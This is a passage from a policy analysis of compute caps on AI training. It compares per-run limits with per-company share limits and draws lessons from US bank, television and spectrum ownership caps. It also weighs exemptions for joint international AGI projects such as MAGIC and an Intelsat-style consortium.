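| Diffusion rule | Chip exports, and the share of a company's compute abroad | Protect America's lead and security | Relative |

The case for a cap can leave out concentrated power altogether. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) gives autonomous AI, military AI that undermines deterrence, engineered pandemics and unemployment as examples of risks that countries might want a cap to reduce, but does not include concentrated power. Finke points out that countries would need to agree on their reasons for a cap to know when to relax it.

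### Two cases that separate the aims

Suppose one company bought every AI chip in the world, which at the end of 2025 meant about 20 million H100-equivalents. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP every two minutes, or about 250,000 a year. The company could comply with a cap of 10^24 FLOP per run, while everyone else who wanted to use AI on a large scale would depend on that company.

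Now suppose ten companies each owned a tenth of those chips. They would all comply with a cap of 10% of the world's compute. But if the chips could work together without delays, each company could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about two weeks, using a thousand times the compute that the other cap allows.

Real companies are already fairly close to the second case. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using less than 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but that training even its older GPT-4 model probably took at least ten times as much compute as a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow.

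Dividing up compute might make a loss of control more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each company that builds a very powerful system has a 1% chance of losing control of it. If ten companies build one and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. Competition might also make each company less careful.

This isn't a good argument for a monopoly, since the owner of the only powerful AI might misuse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentration nor wide access is automatically safe. Much depends on whether people can hold the owners to account and contest their decisions. The paper also warns against treating concentration as a catastrophe in itself. Anyone who predicts that concentration will lead to catastrophe should explain how the owners' influence becomes harmful and why the usual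 ways of correcting it fail.

When to lift a cap also depends on which aim it serves. If the only worry is loss of control, governments can lift the cap once researchers know how to make superintelligence obey its owners. But a superintelligence would give its owners the most power over other people if it obeyed them. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders may therefore want progress on both alignment and power concentration before lifting the restrictions.

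Disputes over data centres show the same split. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour, writing for ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, reject a ban on new American data centres because it wouldn't directly address the risks from AI. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, sees federal policy on data centres as a way to reduce corporate control and shift power towards the public. Both positions make sense given each group's aims, because a ban would leave existing clusters available for dangerous training but might still weaken the companies that want to expand.

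### How an absolute cap might limit concentration

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt would prevent an extreme concentration of power, because nobody would be allowed to build a superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else. They expect that if a private company built one and could control it, perhaps one to ten people would be in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. That group might gain an unrivalled economic or military position.

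A cap could also stop a small lead from growing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a lead could grow even if the leader is no better at developing technology than its rivals. If two countries' economies follow the same path a year apart, and always grow by 10% a year, the leader stays 10% ahead. But if AI makes growth accelerate from 10% a year to 20%, 40% and then 80%, the leader's advantage rises from 10% to 80% in three years, because it is always ahead by its latest year's growth. A cap would help to the extent that it slowed this acceleration.

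A similar process occurs among companies. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes how access to compute leads to better models, which attract customers, whose payments finance more compute. A per-run cap weakens the first step, because once a company has enough chips to reach the cap, adding more doesn't let it train a bigger model.

The effect would be much stronger with a low cap. Many companies could afford the roughly $2 million of chips needed to reach 10^24 FLOP in a year, though they would also need data and skilled staff. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in a year would take about $2 billion of chips, so under the higher cap only rich companies could train the largest legal models.

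However, people can gain a dangerous amount of power without superintelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* discusses how sitting leaders might use an automated army to take complete control of their country. Some of the AI needed for this might be well below the caps. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used only about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. A specialised surveillance system trained with that much compute would fall below even the lowest level at which Miotti's treaty imposes duties. A cap on training therefore limits the concentration of power that would come from superintelligence, but does little to limit concentration that comes from using ordinary AI on a huge scale.

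### How it might protect today's leaders

A cap could also make concentration worse if it stopped newcomers from catching up. That risk depends largely on how the cap treats existing models.

xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, xAI could keep running the model, while a new competitor could train one with at most 10^24 FLOP. The competitor could adapt an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120B, but that model took only about a hundredth of Grok 4's compute. The draft also restricts research into better methods that could help the competitor catch up. Compute is a weak guide to ability, so Grok 4's advantage might be modest, but the competitor would have few legal ways to overcome it.

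Miotti's treaty avoids this problem by banning possession as well as training. xAI would have to withdraw Grok 4, and both companies would face the same limit. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP avoids it by letting the newcomer train a model with up to twice Grok 4's compute. The newcomer would need a lot of money, but no law would stop it from overtaking xAI.

A cap that left old models in use might also preserve the gap between countries. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan, which suggests they expect the gap to matter less over time. Still, a Chinese company that could not train a larger model or study better methods might see the halt as a way to keep it behind American companies.

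Those who benefit from a cap may try to keep it in force. Finke warns that somebody might spend resources on preserving the agreement even after safe AI development becomes possible. This would be easier if the treaty had no provision for ending it or withdrawing from it, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, such a treaty generally ends only if every party consents. A single country that profited from the cap could then keep it in place by refusing consent.

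Aguirre expects a cap to leave plenty of room for startups, because developers that can't make their models ever bigger have more reason to make them better, more varied and more specialised. A company with superintelligence could take over the startups' markets and everyone else's. The argument seems plausible for companies that build specialised products, but less so for cloud computing, where the owner of the most chips would still have a large advantage. Marciniak adds that customers who have adapted their data, security and staff training to one provider may find it expensive to leave, and a cap on training would not change that.

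### Government control of compute

A cap also gives power to whoever enforces it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the same features make compute easy to regulate and useful for control. Officials who can easily measure compute and deny people access to it can use that power to stop a dangerous training run or to punish a political opponent.

Aguirre admits that, within a country, the plan "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation" because the government would have so much say over how people use computing power, but considers this much safer than a merger between governments and the leading AI companies, which would put the most powerful software in state hands. However, in the example in *Keep the Future Human*, the US executive branch starts by asking companies to pause on national security grounds, and the government can introduce oversight and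 licensing by executive order, so a president might acquire these powers without a vote in Congress.

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse parts of their agreement, including centralised data centres, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. They argue that the current course is much riskier, because a few people with superintelligence might impose permanent authoritarian rule. They also note that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

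This answer is stronger the more likely one thinks superintelligence is. Suppose that, without a treaty, there is a 50% chance that somebody builds it, a 20% chance that the builders can control it, and a 50% chance that they then use it to seize lasting power. The overall risk of such a seizure is 5%. A treaty that prevents this reduces the danger of authoritarianism as long as its own powers are less than 5% likely to produce a similar result. But for someone who puts the chance of superintelligence at only 5%, the risk without a treaty is 0.5%, and the treaty's powers could easily be the greater threat. The treaty might still be worthwhile for a separate reason, the risk of extinction.

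Scher and colleagues propose to reduce abuse through shared control between countries, narrowly defined powers and transparency. In their draft, however, only the United States and China share control at first, and their vetoes give other countries and people less protection from the two than the two get from each other.

Aarne and Petrie suggest two further safeguards for controls built into chips. Governments would put the controls only in specialised AI chips, never in personal phones or computers. The chips would also always permit some computing, such as working on small clusters or using models the authorities had already approved as safe, so that no government could cut people off completely.

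Another safeguard is to have several governments issue the licences that chips would need to keep working. If a licence from any one of five governments is enough, a company loses the use of its chips only if all five refuse. That makes political abuse difficult, but one government could also keep a friendly company running while it broke the cap. If the company needs licences from three of the five, a single government can't protect a company that cheats, but any three can shut down an innocent one.

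Aarne and Petrie warn that automatic enforcement could also create an undesirable concentration of power. If chips around the world enforced the same rules and every major state had to approve any change, a state that secretly freed its own chips could block the changes that would free everyone else's. The mere possibility of this, they warn, might lead important states to reject such an agreement. They think an agreement that only verifies compliance would probably be more stable, because other states could respond as soon as they discovered the cheating.

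### Other remedies for concentrated power

Several recent works on concentrated power recommend measures other than a compute limit. Marciniak would combine competition policy with a right to challenge decisions, public research capacity, a say for workers, and systems that work together so that customers can switch more easily. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes that people bargain collectively over the information AI companies use. Aguirre suggests publicly owned AI, payments to people who supply training data, and a public fund that holds shares in AI companies.

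Marciniak's analysis suggests that a share cap might miss its target because the danger to people's rights is greatest when they need a service, can't easily replace its provider, can't see how it makes decisions and have no effective way to challenge them. A company with 5% of the world's compute could meet all these conditions if it ran the only system a country's hospitals used, while one with 15% might meet none of them if it rented chips to customers who could leave at any time. Several apparently independent AI companies may also depend on the same cloud provider, so a regulator who looked only at the AI companies could badly underestimate the concentration.

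Courts and competition authorities would do little against a company or government that was about to gain overwhelming military power, because they work slowly and rely on the state to enforce their decisions. A limit on total compute would apply before anyone became too powerful to regulate. Aarne and Petrie's cap on total data-centre compute comes closest to this, though it applies to states, not companies.

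### A cap for both purposes

To prevent both dangers, regulators would need at least two caps, one on the compute used in each training run and one on each company's share of compute. The per-run cap would stop the ten equal companies from training enormous models, and the share cap would stop one company from buying all the chips. Regulators would have to apply the per-run cap to joint projects too, or the ten companies could combine their chips to train a single model. Regulators would also have to count rented chips towards the share cap.

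A share cap rises with the world's total compute, so a government worried about how many AI systems one company could run would also need a fixed ceiling.

The cap would also have to apply to countries, because a government could take over all ten companies on its territory. This is probably the hardest part to negotiate. Five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. To lower their share to 50% without scrapping any chips, the five would have to stop adding compute while all the other owners together expanded theirs to almost two and a half times as much.

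The agreement could avoid protecting today's leaders by banning the largest existing models or requiring their owners to share them. Aarne and Petrie describe a form of sharing between states in which the recipient runs a model privately on its own chips but can't copy its parameters, and the owner may charge a market price. A newcomer could then use a leading model but would still depend on a competitor's technology.

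Finally, the agreement would need a way to end. Finke recommends a fixed period with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. During that period, a new organisation would work out the conditions for developing AI safely. A fixed period makes it harder for those who benefit from the cap to keep it forever, but companies that expect it to expire may stockpile chips. This is a good reason to let the share cap outlast the per-run cap, especially since concentrated power would become more dangerous once developers could safely build stronger AI.

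## Ownership caps in banking, broadcasting and spectrum

American regulators have limited how much of an industry one company may hold since at least 1941, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, barred anyone from owning more than three television stations. Later limits on television companies, mobile carriers and banks are useful models for a per-entity cap on compute because there are decades of experience with how companies and officials behave under them. These limits deal only with concentration, so they offer no guidance on how much compute is safe.

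### Banks may grow past 10% but not merge past it

Under the US Code, a company needs the Federal Reserve's approval before it acquires a bank. Since 1994, regulators may not approve a merger between banks from different states if the resulting bank would control more than 10% of the deposits in the country's insured banks and savings institutions, according to the US Code (1994). The bank's share includes deposits at all its insured affiliates, so an owner can't avoid the limit by keeping two banks legally separate.

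The limit doesn't apply to growth without mergers. A bank with 9% of deposits can't buy one with 2%, but it may open branches and attract customers until it has 11%, or even 20%.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress added a second 10% limit in section 622 of the Dodd-Frank Act. The Federal Reserve's *Concentration Limits on Large Financial Companies* (2014) put it into effect. A financial company generally may not merge with or acquire another company if the result would have more than 10% of the liabilities of all financial companies. Liabilities are roughly what a company owes, so this limit also covers companies that borrow in ways other than taking deposits. The limit applies to foreign banking organisations too, according to *FRB Releases First Determination of Aggregate Consolidated Liabilities of All Financial Companies*.

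The ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Calculates Liability Concentration Limit* (2015) reported that the first official total was about $21.63 trillion, which put the limit at $2.16 trillion. A company with liabilities of $2 trillion could have bought another with up to about $160 billion, but it could have grown to $3 trillion on its own. The Federal Reserve (2014) explained that a company at the limit can't get around it by using merchant banking, which means investing in ordinary businesses, to take control of another company.

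Both laws make an exception for failing banks, since a large competitor may be the only buyer able to take over the deposits at short notice. In 2023, JPMorgan Chase held more than 10% of the country's deposits, so it could not have bought a healthy bank of any size, but it was able to buy First Republic Bank after that bank failed. The exception protects depositors, but it also lets the biggest banks grow in a crisis.

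Congress also barred banks from using mergers to build up more than 30% of the deposits in any one state, but let each state change or abolish this limit. More than 15 states later abolished it, often at the urging of bank lobbyists, according to ILSR, an advocacy institute. In many cases, the local press didn't mention the repeal. The national limits are still in force.

### How Congress arrived at 39%

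By 1984, the FCC had raised its limit on television ownership from three stations to twelve. In 1985, it also barred any owner's stations from reaching more than 25% of the country's television households, according to the FCC's *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission's Rules* (2026), a draft of the order that later repealed the limit. The FCC added this limit because twelve stations in the largest cities reach far more people than twelve in small towns. In 1996, Congress told the FCC to raise the audience limit to 35% and remove the limit on the number of stations.

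An owner's "reach" includes every household in the markets where it has a station, whether or not anyone is watching. Broadcasters complained that this greatly exaggerated their influence. Their trade association said that in 2024, even in prime time, fewer than 10% of Americans were watching broadcast stations in any given minute.

In June 2003, the FCC raised the limit to 45%. A coalition ranging from the National Rifle Association to Common Cause, which campaigns for accountable government, feared that big companies would gain too much control over what Americans watch. Negotiators in Congress agreed to restore the 35% limit, but the White House threatened a veto. Senator Ted Stevens, until then a leading supporter of 35%, settled with the White House on 39%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deal on TV Cap Fractures Coalition*.

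The compromise limit of 39% meant that the owners of CBS and Fox did not have to sell any stations. CBS's stations reached 38.8% of homes and Fox's reached 37.8%, TVWeek (2003) reported. Takeovers had already put both owners above 35%, and they were operating under FCC waivers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Media Owners May Have to Sell*. Fox's owner could have complied with a 35% limit by selling its six smallest stations. The European Audiovisual Observatory called 39% "just enough" for the two companies to keep their holdings.

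The limit still kept CBS and Fox from expanding much into new markets, while ABC and NBC had room to grow. But it was based on what the largest owners already had, and nobody had worked out how much concentration would do harm.

### The UHF discount

Owners could often reach far more than 39% of the country's households, because the FCC counted only half of the households in a market if the owner's station there broadcast on UHF (ultra-high frequency) channels. An owner with only UHF stations could reach 78%. One with VHF (very high frequency) stations in markets with 20% of households and UHF stations in markets with another 38% would reach 58% but count as reaching 39%.

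The discount made sense when the FCC introduced it in 1985, because analogue UHF signals reached fewer people than VHF signals. That reason disappeared in June 2009, when full-power stations finished switching to digital broadcasting, for which UHF is at least as good. The FCC didn't abolish the discount until 2016, and it brought it back in 2017 after two broadcasters asked it to reconsider. The first decision halved the maximum reach of a UHF owner and the second doubled it, while the official limit stayed at 39%.

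### Repeal of the television limit

In March 2026, the FCC's Media Bureau waived the limit so that Nexstar, a large station owner, could buy its competitor TEGNA. The combined company would reach 54.5% of the national audience even after the UHF discount, according to the FCC's *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of TEGNA Inc* (2026). The bureau stressed that Nexstar would own fewer than 15% of the country's full-power stations, but the rule limited audience reach, not the share of stations owned.

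On 6 August 2026, the FCC voted to repeal the limit. From 11 January 2027, it will judge each deal individually, according to its November notice (FCC, 2026). Its main argument is that the media market has changed since 2003, when it kept a limit so that the national networks would still need independently owned local stations to show their programmes. The networks can now reach viewers through streaming.

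The vote was 2–1. Commissioner Anna M. Gomez called the repeal unlawful because Congress had set the limit and only Congress could change it (*Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, 2026). In November, unions and nonprofit groups asked the Ninth Circuit appeals court to suspend the repeal while it hears their case (Butts, *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule*, 2026). Two pay-television industry associations filed similar challenges in Washington, D.C. (Jacobson, *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion*, 2026). In early December 2026, the 39% limit was still formally in force, but it would end in five weeks unless a court intervened.

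Antitrust law, which applies with or without an ownership limit, may still stop the Nexstar deal. Thirteen states sued and won a preliminary injunction, and Nexstar's appeal against it came before the Ninth Circuit on 17 November (Jacobson (2026), *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal*). The trial will begin in July 2027, according to Law360's *Nexstar-Tegna Merger Challenge Gets July 2027 Trial Date*. That is almost two years after the companies agreed to merge.

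### A spectrum cap with room for four carriers

Spectrum is the range of radio frequencies that mobile networks and broadcasters use, measured in megahertz (MHz). In the 1990s, the FCC limited each mobile carrier to 45 MHz in any one area, or 55 MHz in rural areas. The cap covered a total of 180 MHz, according to the FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review* (2001), so the 45 MHz limit guaranteed room for at least four carriers. Under a 55 MHz limit, three carriers could take 165 MHz and leave only 15 MHz for a fourth, making it a much weaker competitor.

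The number had a clearer rationale than 39% did, because the FCC wanted a minimum number of competitors in each area. In 1999, it kept the cap, partly because a fixed number is simple to apply and companies know in advance which deals they can make. It thought this helped small businesses most, since they can't easily afford a long individual review.

Two years later, in November 2001, the FCC (2001) raised the cap to 55 MHz everywhere and announced that it would end on 1 January 2003. Competition had grown, and the older cellular companies' share of subscribers had fallen from 86% to about 75% during 1999 alone. Some carriers were also running short of capacity in big cities. Verizon Wireless, AT&T Wireless and VoiceStream had all reached the 45 MHz limit in several markets, according to *FCC Loosens Spectrum Cap* (Nobel, 2001). Nancy Victory, who headed the Commerce Department's telecommunications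 agency, had urged the FCC to repeal the cap promptly.

There were six nationwide carriers at the time, and eWeek's *Tipping the FCCs Cap* (2001) predicted that the number probably wouldn't change. By 2020, mergers had reduced it to three. The cap would have obstructed at least the first merger, Cingular's 2004 purchase of AT&T Wireless, because AT&T Wireless alone had already reached 45 MHz in several markets. But repeal may not have caused all the later consolidation, since the FCC reviewed each merger and could have refused it, and would have had to raise a 45 MHz cap anyway as it released more spectrum.

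The FCC now uses a screen of about one third of the spectrum suitable for mobile service in an area. It looks more closely at any deal that takes a carrier above the screen, but may still approve it. In the terms used for compute, the FCC replaced a hard cap set as a fixed quantity with a regulatory threshold set as a share.

### Buying competitors and buying chips

A limit like the one on bank mergers would do little to restrict AI companies, which can grow by ordering new chips. The television rule goes further because it applies to new licences as well as transfers of existing ones. The spectrum cap went further still, since it limited what a carrier could hold at any time.

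Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and one company has 1.8 million of them, or 9%. The table applies each type of rule, set at 10%. For the spectrum type, this is a fixed cap of 2 million. For the television type, suppose also that companies need a licence to buy chips.

| What happens | Bank type | Television type | Spectrum type |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company buys a competitor with 400,000 | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
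| It buys 400,000 new chips from a manufacturer | Allowed | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Competitors scrap 3 million old chips, which raises its share to 10.6% | Allowed, but no more mergers | Allowed, but no more purchases | Allowed |
| It doubles its compute with new chips, and so does everyone else | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited |

The type of cap used in television is probably the best fit for a share cap on compute. It would apply to growth through new chips, but it wouldn't force a company to sell anything because of what its competitors did.

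However, the television and spectrum rules both depend on licences, which American companies don't need for AI chips at home. Nobody may broadcast without the FCC's permission, and anyone with a receiver can detect an unlicensed station, whereas a cluster of chips is much easier to hide. Congress would first have to create a licensing system, like the one *A Narrow Path* proposes for data centres. Without one, a regulator could still block takeovers, but it would have to search for companies that had bought too many chips.

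A compute cap could mostly do without the exception for failing banks. Depositors need immediate access to their money, so regulators want a buyer within days. If an AI company fails, its creditors can sell its chips to several buyers over a few months, and none of them has to be near the cap. A temporary exception might still be reasonable if hospitals or other essential services depended on the failed company's systems.

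### Affiliates, investors and leases

A compute cap could copy the affiliate rules in these laws more directly than any other part. Bank regulators add up the deposits of all affiliated banks. The television rule counts companies under common control together and also covers stations in which an owner's stockholders, partners, officers or directors have a large enough interest. Similar rules would stop an AI developer from evading a cap through companies it controls.

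If a company owned 20% or more of a carrier, even without controlling it, the FCC generally counted the carrier's spectrum towards that company's cap. A similar rule would matter a great deal in AI, where cloud companies invest in developers that are also their customers. Suppose the cloud company that rents three sites to Alder, the invented developer in the earlier example, also bought a quarter of Alder's shares. Alder and its joint venture together own 200,000 H100-equivalents, which a 20% test would add to the cloud company's total. The rented chips are already in that total, so the regulator shouldn't count them again.

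A fixed percentage gives companies a reason to stop just below it. An investor with 19% of a developer's shares might still have a lot of influence, especially if the developer depends on the investor for chips. In 1999 the FCC let passive institutional investors hold larger stakes than other investors before it counted them. A regulator would probably want to do the same for pension funds, which may own shares in every large AI company without trying to run any of them.

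Leases are a bigger problem for compute than they were for spectrum. The FCC warned in 2001 that if carriers could lease spectrum without its approval, questions about who controlled the spectrum would arise outside the agency's normal reviews. AI companies already lease compute routinely, so a cap based on these laws would need a separate rule on leases.

### Measuring the total

Officials could find out the total for each of these limits. Banks report their deposits, the number of television households in each market is known, and the FCC decided how much spectrum carriers could use. For compute, there are only outside estimates of the world total.

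A national total would be easier to establish, since a government can require every data centre on its territory to report its chips. The American bank limit uses a national total, which excludes deposits held abroad. A compute cap that excluded foreign data centres would give companies a reason to build their next data centre abroad and use it over the internet.

The total would also change much faster. If the world's stock of compute grew 2.5-fold in a year, a company that kept exactly 10% of it would appear to have 25% when measured against last year's total. The regulator would need to update the total every month or quarter. A fixed cap would be even harder to maintain. The FCC could leave its 45 MHz cap in place for years because the spectrum under the cap hardly grew. If compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a cap set at a fixed number of chips would fall from a tenth of the world's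 compute to less than a sixtieth in two years.

Fast growth also weakens the case for leaving concentration to the antitrust courts. If the world's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it would grow almost sixfold between the Nexstar merger agreement and the start of the trial.

The history of the UHF discount is a reason to be careful about how a compute cap counts chips. Suppose a regulator counted chips used only for inference at half their speed, because they seemed less dangerous than chips used for training. A company that used all its chips for inference could then have twice the official limit. If running models later became the main source of danger or power, the company would have a strong reason to defend the discount, as UHF broadcasters did. A law could avoid this by making the discount expire after a year or two unless the regulator justified it again.

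Even an accurate total may not measure power well. The FCC defended its repeal partly by arguing that a company's national reach doesn't necessarily reflect its bargaining strength or market power. A company's share of compute has the same weakness, which is a better argument for keeping antitrust law alongside a cap than for having no cap.

### Choosing the number and keeping it

A share cap of 10% guarantees at least ten separate holders, just as the spectrum cap guaranteed at least four carriers. A government could choose the percentage by deciding how many independent AI companies it wanted. But if Congress bargained as it did in 2003, it would probably choose a number slightly above the largest existing owner's share. Google owned about 25% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the cap might be 26%. Four companies could then own all of the compute. Such a cap would keep Google's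 share from growing much, but it wouldn't reduce anyone's share.

A regulator's power to change a cap can also depend on whether Congress put the number in a statute or told the regulator to put it in its own rules. In 1996 and 2004, Congress told the FCC to modify its rules and named the percentage they should contain. The FCC argues that it kept the power to change them again, citing a 2002 decision in which a federal court said that Congress could have prevented this by putting the 35% figure in the statute itself. The 1994 bank limit is in the statute, which bars regulators from approving mergers that would exceed it, and regulators have no general power to change it.

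Setting the number in a statute suits a share cap much better than a per-run cap. The same percentage can apply however much total compute grows, but a per-run cap has to change as training methods improve, so a statute would be a poor place for it. Congress could fix the percentage and the rules on affiliates, and leave an agency to measure the total.

It would also have to decide whether the agency could grant waivers. The FCC sees individual review as more flexible, since a deal above 39% might serve the public and one below it might not. But discretion gives officials leverage over the companies they regulate. Before receiving its waiver, Nexstar made promises to the FCC about local news, the prices it charges pay-television companies, and equal-opportunity employment. An expert quoted in *FCC Killed the Broadcast TV Ownership Cap* (Manfredi, 2026) warned that the new approach would let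 the FCC's chairman shake down broadcasters. An official who could grant or refuse a waiver to an AI company might have even more influence, because the company's software may advise or inform hundreds of millions of people. A firm limit with few exceptions would give officials less leverage.

### Competitors outside the law

The limit on television ownership lost support partly because broadcasters' new competitors didn't have to obey it. A streaming service can reach every household in the country without an FCC broadcast licence. Broadcasters told the FCC that the rule now artificially limited their ability to compete, and the FCC largely agreed.

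American AI companies would make the same complaint about foreign developers. The problem hardly arises for mobile networks, because a carrier needs spectrum and antennas where its customers are, whereas an AI developer can train a model in one country and sell it in another. A law could include any foreign company that sells AI services in the United States, much as the Dodd-Frank limit includes foreign banks, but it could not cover a foreign company that sells only at home or a foreign government that builds data centres for its own use.

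## Exemptions for a joint international project

Some plans for compute caps exempt an AI project that several countries run together. The joint project could train larger models, while everyone else must stay under the cap. Supporters hope this would let research on very powerful AI continue without a race. Other plans apply the cap to everyone, including any joint project, until governments agree to lift it.

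### One legal developer

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an institution with a worldwide monopoly on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The United States and China might lead the founding group, but every country could join.

Members would require cloud companies to block larger training runs by anyone else, and would check that other members did the same. Hausenloy and colleagues think this needs no new monitoring at home, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' runs. This tracking would miss a company that trains on its own chips. Later, members would also monitor the chip supply chain, and refuse to export AI chips or the equipment to make them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

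Under the exemption, MAGIC would start with models about as capable as the best existing ones, which in 2023 meant GPT-4, and try to make versions that people could understand and whose abilities had known limits. It would build something more capable only after proving those versions safe. If it couldn't prove that, it would stop and wait for new evidence.

The facility would have no connection to the internet. Its scientists would accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and could go to prison for leaking secrets. After leaving, they could not work on similar projects elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which had about 130,000 workers at its peak, as proof that a huge programme can keep a secret. But Soviet spies inside the project passed details of the bomb to Moscow.

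Leaks would also weaken the cap. MAGIC's researchers would look for ways to get the same abilities from smaller models. If a method that cut the compute needed tenfold leaked, anyone could build with 10^24 FLOP what used to take 10^25. MAGIC would therefore vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries, so most members would be supporting a project whose work they couldn't read.

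In return, members would share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits to be scientific and medical discoveries made by specialised systems, and sharing these discoveries would cost almost nothing. Profits from general-purpose AI might follow if MAGIC learned to control it. The proposal contains no formula for dividing them and no voting rules.

Miotti's recommendations to the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit would give MAGIC more power. MAGIC would set and update the cap, certify the national regulators who judge smaller runs, and maintain a "kill switch" to stop AI development or withdraw a model in an emergency. Regulators would practise using it, for instance by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

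This creates a conflict of interest, because the only exempt developer would decide how much compute its potential competitors could use. If MAGIC lowered the cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was responding to better training methods or protecting its monopoly. A separate body should set the cap, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, where the technical agency has no AI project of its own.

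A joint project doesn't have to be a monopoly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership between governments and companies that would develop leading AI systems or buy access to them for a broad group of countries. It is partly modeled on Gavi, an international partnership that supplies vaccines. Because the Collaborative aims to spread access, it could work without a ban on other developers. *A Narrow Path* is closer to MAGIC because its plan would channel all frontier development through one international body.

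### Keeping everyone under the cap

Scher and colleagues reject a joint project as a way to build superintelligence soon. They argue that nobody knows how to make such a system pursue human goals, and that an international organisation wouldn't either. Their draft forbids every member from developing superintelligence "by any means", which rules out developing it jointly.

The draft's exceptions for runs above the cap include safety evaluations. This could allow researchers to train a larger model to study its dangers, if neither the United States nor China objected.

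A joint project appears only among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. The restrictions might stay until researchers have a several-year record of solving problems in AI alignment, experts agree on which methods work for superintelligence, governments have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring is ready to take over. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

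MAGIC reverses this order, because the joint project would do the research that shows whether going further is safe. The choice depends a lot on whether methods that work on small models also work on large ones. If they do, researchers can build their record within the cap, and an early exemption adds danger for little gain. If they don't, years of success with small models might be weak evidence that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and somebody would eventually have to experiment above the cap. The exception for safety evaluations might be enough for those experiments, and it is much narrower than a permanent exemption for one institution.

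The draft also makes it easy for the United States and China to create a joint project later. An amendment needs only the consent of the Executive Council, whose initial members are those two countries. Other countries may recommend amendments, but the council can ignore them. The two governments could therefore legalise a project of their own while the cap still bound everyone else. Scher and colleagues expect that the council may add members with power or leverage over AI, which would help those countries but not the rest.

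Aguirre's plan exempts no project. Anything above the caps stays illegal until states agree to lift them, so no institution gets a privileged position. But a higher limit would apply to everyone at once, and the countries with the most chips could use the extra room first, so the race might start again.

### An organisation modelled on Intelsat

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, contains a more detailed design, including a draft treaty. Forethought calls the design a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The design is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built a global network of communications satellites in the 1960s.

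Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains how the United States shared control of Intelsat without giving up much of it. Under the interim agreements of 1964, the United States had 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5% from other members, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. If members hadn't agreed after 60 days, some of these decisions needed only another 8.5%, which Canada, Australia and Japan together held, so the Europeans could only delay those decisions. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

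The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of the votes at 40%. They also created a procedure for setting up separate satellite systems, which the interim agreements had prohibited. The United States had promised in 1964 to renegotiate, largely as a concession to the Europeans, who expected to bargain from a stronger position once the American technological lead shrank. In return, it got quick interim agreements on favourable terms. If its lead in AI were growing, the United States might be less willing to make the same trade.

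In Forethought's design, the founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four have important roles in making chips. Other countries, including China and Taiwan, could join later. The design leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join.

The draft treaty lets a member train a model above 10^27 FLOP only with the project's approval and under oversight to ensure that the model can't do much to automate AI research. The project could change this threshold. These terms are looser than Forethought's own summary, in which members ban all frontier training outside the project. As in MAGIC, the project would have a conflict of interest, because it would license its own competitors.

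The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise be. Forethought accepts that this would speed up AI development, but the aim is to get so far ahead that the project could slow down or pause at dangerous moments. People who want a cap because nobody can yet control such systems would probably see the faster development as a reason to refuse the exemption, though people mainly worried about a close race between rivals might accept it.

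### Votes on the largest decisions

The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15%. The project would reserve 10% for all countries in good standing, meaning those that hadn't broken the cap or attacked members. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would have no votes.

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone with its 52% of the votes. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its parameters, would need two-thirds. All nine founders together would have 67%, barely enough. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project divided the votes among the remaining 77%, the American share would rise to 52/77, or about 68%, and the United States could make major decisions alone too.

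The summary of the design also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, so any four of the nine could block a decision. The draft treaty leaves this rule out, although it may be the only effective limit on American control.

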